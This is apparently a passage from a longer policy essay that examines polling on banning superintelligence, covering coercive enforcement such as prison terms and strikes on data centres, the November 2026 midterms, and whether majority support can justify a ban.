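The president and Congress answer to voters, most of whom tell pollsters they like the idea of banning superintelligence. But pollsters have rarely asked what a government should do to someone who builds it anyway.

### How many people want a ban

The week after Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against. Among Republicans, 63% were in favour.

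A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The survey also found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is safe, or that nobody ever should. That total combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would let companies go ahead if they passed a test.

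YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain on January 16 and 17, 2025, for ControlAI, another campaign group. The group's *2025 Poll Results* show 60% support for prohibiting AI smarter than humans and 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. People seem more willing to ban a specific dangerous ability than intelligence in general.

Polls by news organisations have found widespread worry about AI but less support for stopping its development. In the same month as the Data for Progress survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, because a person could want to pause the most advanced systems while other work continues. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that in an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast,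 and about 8 in 10 thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Opinion in other countries

The best international evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

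Among the proposals, none of which was a ban, those that put safety first won about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first. Whether the rules were national or international mattered only about a quarter as much. People in five of the countries preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, which is a difficulty for a treaty that would put those two countries in charge. Brazilians preferred international rules but also slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves, so Nora and the treaty's supporters could both cite the Brazilian results.

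Social Europe describes a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know.

Treaties also do well in American polls. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 55% of likely voters wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% didn't. The question warned them that China might carry on without restrictions. Shared standards are much milder than a ban, but a University of Maryland survey came closer to the draft AI treaty by asking about a ban on developing lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency. After reading arguments on both sides, 74% of Americans were in favour.

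### A ban beats no regulation but loses to safety standards

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters two questions about a ban. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than any in existence, until research showed that such systems would be safe. The alternative to the ban was no regulation in the first question and mandatory safety standards in the second. The institute also asked a similar pair of questions about local data centres.

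| Choice | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

In one result from this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban, and in another only 21% did, so a campaigner and an AI company could each accurately report the figure that suited them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were mostly rejecting the absence of rules.

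Supporters of a ban have a good objection to the second question. The standards it described would require safeguards that stop AI from escaping human control, and supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to build them. Voters were therefore choosing between a ban and safeguards that the question assumed to exist. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If no company can show this, these voters have in effect agreed to a ban, though the statement didn't use the word. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when the pollster mentions no drawbacks or alternatives, so the 82% figure probably overstates their commitment.

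Polls on data centres also disagree. A Gallup survey in May 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In June, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll by the consultancy Milltown in which 38% would support a data centre near their home and 34% would oppose it. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. Gallup's mention of AI may have increased opposition, or the two firms may have surveyed different kinds of people.

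Mentioning China can also change people's answers. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, the share of people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after they considered China possibly leading the world in AI. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters in a Fox News poll still preferred a careful approach to a rapid one aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

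The groups that pay for polls about bans usually want strict rules. Their numbers can still be accurate, and the Fox and AP-NORC results suggest that the underlying worry is real. But sponsors choose which alternatives to offer, and in the institute's survey that choice made a difference of 42 percentage points.

### Prison, seizure and bombs

None of these polls asks whether a developer should go to prison, whether the police should seize chips, or whether anyone should bomb a data centre. Such questions seem extremely rare. The Sanders and Casar bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years, but the poll question, as Common Dreams describes it, covered only the pause and the prohibition, which 68% of voters supported. Academic surveys have the same gap. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported a global ban on data centres large enough to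 train AI smarter than humans, without mentioning how anyone would enforce it.

The closest thing to a question about coercion concerned Anthropic. On February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum, Morning Consult asked 1,976 American adults about using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply. ITIF, the think tank that commissioned the poll, reports in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) that 45% were opposed and 35% in favour. Among Republicans 54% were in favour, compared with 28% of Democrats, so many people may have been judging the administration that would use the power. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The question was also about making a company serve the military, and someone who opposed that might still support forcing a company to stop building superintelligence.

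The nearest comparison for airstrikes on data centres is strikes on nuclear sites. In 2010 the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons about attacking the nuclear sites of an imaginary country that was developing a bomb. Only about half of Americans and a third of Britons were in favour when the country was an autocracy, and support was about 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13 lower in Britain when it was a democracy. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a CNN poll found that 44% of Americans approved and 56% disapproved. A strike on a data centre would probably start with less support, because everybody already knows what a nuclear bomb can do.

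### Does Security Council approval help?

Many people can't judge whether a distant threat justifies a war, and they may not trust their president's judgment. In a 2011 article, Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi, Jason Reifler and Peter Feaver argued that approval from an international body gives these people a second opinion. In their survey experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor, endorsement by an international institution raised support, mainly among people who valued such institutions and had little confidence in the president.

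In 2004, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter also found that presidents' approval ratings rose by up to 9 points more in a military dispute when the Security Council backed the United States. In an experiment in Japan published in 2015, Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda found that the Council's approval made Japanese people more willing to support American military action. The effect therefore isn't limited to Americans, though Japan is an American ally and wasn't the target of the proposed action.

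Chapman later argued that approval is most informative when it comes from governments that usually object. If Russia and China voted for a strike on a data centre, a sceptical voter in Chicago would have good reason to think the danger was real. A veto would be less informative, since Russia might be protecting an ally. The draft AI treaty lets its members use force without going to the Council, so they could act faster but would give up this source of support.

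These experiments measure only perceived legitimacy, and the people under the bombs are not usually in the sample.

### The elections of November 2026

An election is a harder test of what people want than a poll, because voters have to choose between candidates, not single policies. In November 2026 Democrats took control of Congress, and opposition to AI data centres was prominent in many campaigns. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that pro-AI campaign groups spent heavily but struggled to turn the money into victories.

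The clearest results came from local ballots, where voters could decide on data centres directly. The side that wanted to limit data centres won 40 of 41 contests (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

It is much less certain that AI decided the races for Congress. Newsweek counted 15 House Republicans who had lost their seats by the day after the election, 13 of whom had records of supporting faster AI adoption. But Republicans generally had a bad year, and on average they were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats. Newsweek's count would be more informative if compared with the share of winning Republicans who had similar records.

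Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters. A majority told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But AI came last, at 1%, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, as Mills reports. The difference in questions probably explains much of the gap, since a voter can have several top issues but may give only one main reason for a vote. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, so a politician could win few votes by promising a ban but still lose some by looking too close to the industry.

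Even local victories against data centres are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% within months in 2026, while views on regulating AI hardly changed. A person may vote for a land-use rule against a data centre because of her electricity bill and have no opinion about the AI being trained there. Her vote doesn't show whether she would support imprisoning engineers who violate a ban.

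### What a majority can justify

Majorities can be badly informed. About seven in ten Americans supported the invasion of Iraq when it began in March 2003, and most believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons that he turned out not to have. Majorities can also be unjust. In a national poll in March 1942, 93% of Americans approved of moving Japanese immigrants who weren't citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59% approved of moving American citizens of Japanese descent too. How dangerous Nora's training run is doesn't depend on whether 68% of people support banning it or only 30% do.

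Polls can still be evidence against the complaint that a few frightened researchers are trying to impose a ban on everyone else. They also help predict how well a ban could be enforced, because more witnesses will come forward and fewer juries will refuse to convict if most people support the law. But for philosophers like Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano, who think a fair vote can bind people who disagree with the result, a poll is a poor substitute for a law. Respondents answer in a few seconds, often about something they have never considered, and choose from options the sponsor picked, whereas Congress can compare a ban with standards and licences in open debate before it votes.

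The polls don't show whether people in São Paulo would accept foreign governments bombing a Brazilian data centre. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,066 Brazilians but didn't ask them about this. A large American majority for such a strike would only show that Americans were willing to impose the risk on other people.

In the United States, polls on AI bans differ from proposed statutes mostly in detail. A voter can tell Data for Progress that she wants superintelligence banned without considering the penalty, but a senator who votes for the Sanders and Casar bill would also be voting for its 20-year penalty and would have to defend it to voters like her.
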